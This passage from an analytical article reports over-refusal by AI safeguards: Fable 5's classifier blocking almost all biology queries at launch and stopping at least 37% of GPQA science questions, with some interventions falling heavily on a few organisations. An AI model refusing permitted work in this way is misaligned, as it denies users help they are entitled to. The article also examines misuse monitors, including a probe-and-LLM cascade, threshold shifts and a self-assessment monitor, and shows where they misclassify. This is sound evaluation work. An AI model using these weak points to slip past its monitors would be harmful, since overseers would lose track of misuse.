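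Sending the request to a person is slower and usually happens after the system has answered. The volume can also grow suddenly. If a service gets 100,000 requests a day and 1% are unfamiliar, reviewers who need three minutes for each have 50 hours of work a day. If a new market then adds 5,000 requests in an unfamiliar language, reviewing them takes another 250 hours. The operator needs a rule for what happens when the queue is full, because it will apply to most unfamiliar requests on such a day.

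The lasting benefit of human review is the labels it produces. Once reviewers have found enough harmless examples in a random sample of the unfamiliar requests, the new type can have its own threshold and leave the queue.

### Two thresholds in Gemini's cascade

Sending doubtful cases to a stronger classifier is the easiest of these options to automate. Kramár and colleagues tested it with their cyber-misuse probe for Gemini. Their cascade accepts a request if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above an upper threshold, and sends everything in between to a prompted language model.

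The cascade performed best when it sent roughly 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the team's weighted measure of error, it did better than either the probe alone (2.64%) or Flash alone (2.04%). It could match Flash with about a fiftieth of the compute. Sending more than about 8% of requests to Flash made the results worse, probably because the probe correctly classifies many of the clear cases that Flash gets wrong. For example, Flash flagged 14.1% of short harmless security requests, compared with 6.7% for the probe. Flash also worked better as a second stage than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

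Kramár and colleagues warn that most of the error bars overlap, so these differences are uncertain. The case for the cascade's low cost is much stronger than the case for referring any exact share of requests.

It is also unclear whether the two thresholds would transfer to new traffic. Kramár and colleagues describe setting them on validation data, and the switch from non-coding prompts in that data to coding prompts in the test data could have made a good test of transfer. But the published curves come from trying many thresholds on the test data and plotting the results. The team considers this harmless because they varied only one parameter, which is reasonable for comparing designs. However, the curves don't show how a pair of thresholds fixed in advance would have performed.

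Suppose the engineer in the invented example chooses thresholds of 1.34 and 2.33, so that 8% of harmless mathematics questions go to a language model. Things could go wrong if she then applies the same thresholds to stories.

| Request | Accepted at once | Sent to the language model | Flagged at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless mathematics | 91% | 8% | 1% |
| Harmless stories | 63% | 27% | 9% |
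| Harmful mathematics | 5% | 20% | 75% |
| Harmful stories | 25% | 37% | 37% |

The language model now has more than three times as many harmless requests to read. Even if it never makes a mistake, it can't correct the filter's immediate decisions, which flag 9% of harmless stories and accept 25% of harmful ones. A cascade therefore corrects errors only where the first stage's score is uncertain, and a shift can make the first stage produce confident scores that are wrong. To avoid this, the system could send every request of an unfamiliar type to the second stage, whatever its score.

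The share of requests that the cascade sends to the language model has jumped from 8% to 27%, a useful warning sign that the operator can see without any labels.

The second stage's error rates can also depend on the kind of request. Flash gives a verdict instead of a score, so it has no threshold to reset for each task type. It flagged 0.3% of ordinary coding requests, 14.1% of short harmless security requests and 19.7% of harmless multi-turn security conversations. An operator who uses a stronger classifier for unfamiliar requests has to measure its errors on those requests too.

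### Error rates by use in deployed filters

Developers rarely publish false-positive rates for each use of a deployed filter, though Anthropic's account of its biology safeguards comes close to doing so. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that many of the blocks would be false positives. It later rewrote the classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's testing, the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model fell by about 85%.

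This is a large improvement for one subject, but it isn't an FPR, because the count includes requests that the classifier is meant to stop, such as dual-use questions on virology and toxicology, and Anthropic gives no total for harmless biology requests. If the launch version stopped nearly every biology query, the classifier would still stop about 15% of them after an 85% reduction. By comparison, Axios (2026), in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Both figures measure change, so neither shows which subject now has more false alarms.

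Outside tests show more clearly how uneven the original filter was. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when refusals counted as failures, so the safeguards must have stopped at least 37% of the questions. The effect on the model's overall score was much smaller.

Interventions that affect little traffic overall can still fall heavily on a few users. On his weblog, Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's estimate that a planned set of interventions would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the interventions would affect at least 30% of their requests. Anthropic withdrew the policy after researchers protested.

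The same caution applies to a newer monitor. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, Anthropic safeguards blog, October 2026) describes a system that adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, asking the model to assess the conversation. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, whether it refused and how urgently a person should review the case. This takes little computation because the model has already processed the conversation.

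On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a 1% false-positive rate. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't reflect harm that both systems miss. The assessor also changes with every new version of Claude, and a setting that gives a 1% false-positive rate for one version may not do so for the next.

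The 1% FPR is an overall figure, so if creative writing made up 5% of harmless conversations, self-assessment could flag up to 20% of those creative-writing conversations and still have an FPR of 1%. The consequences would be milder than for a filter that blocks, because Business Today reports that self-assessment only marks conversations for further investigation, while other safeguards block in real time. A novelist whose murder scene is flagged would still get an answer, but the conversation might be queued for review, and Anthropic might keep it for longer.
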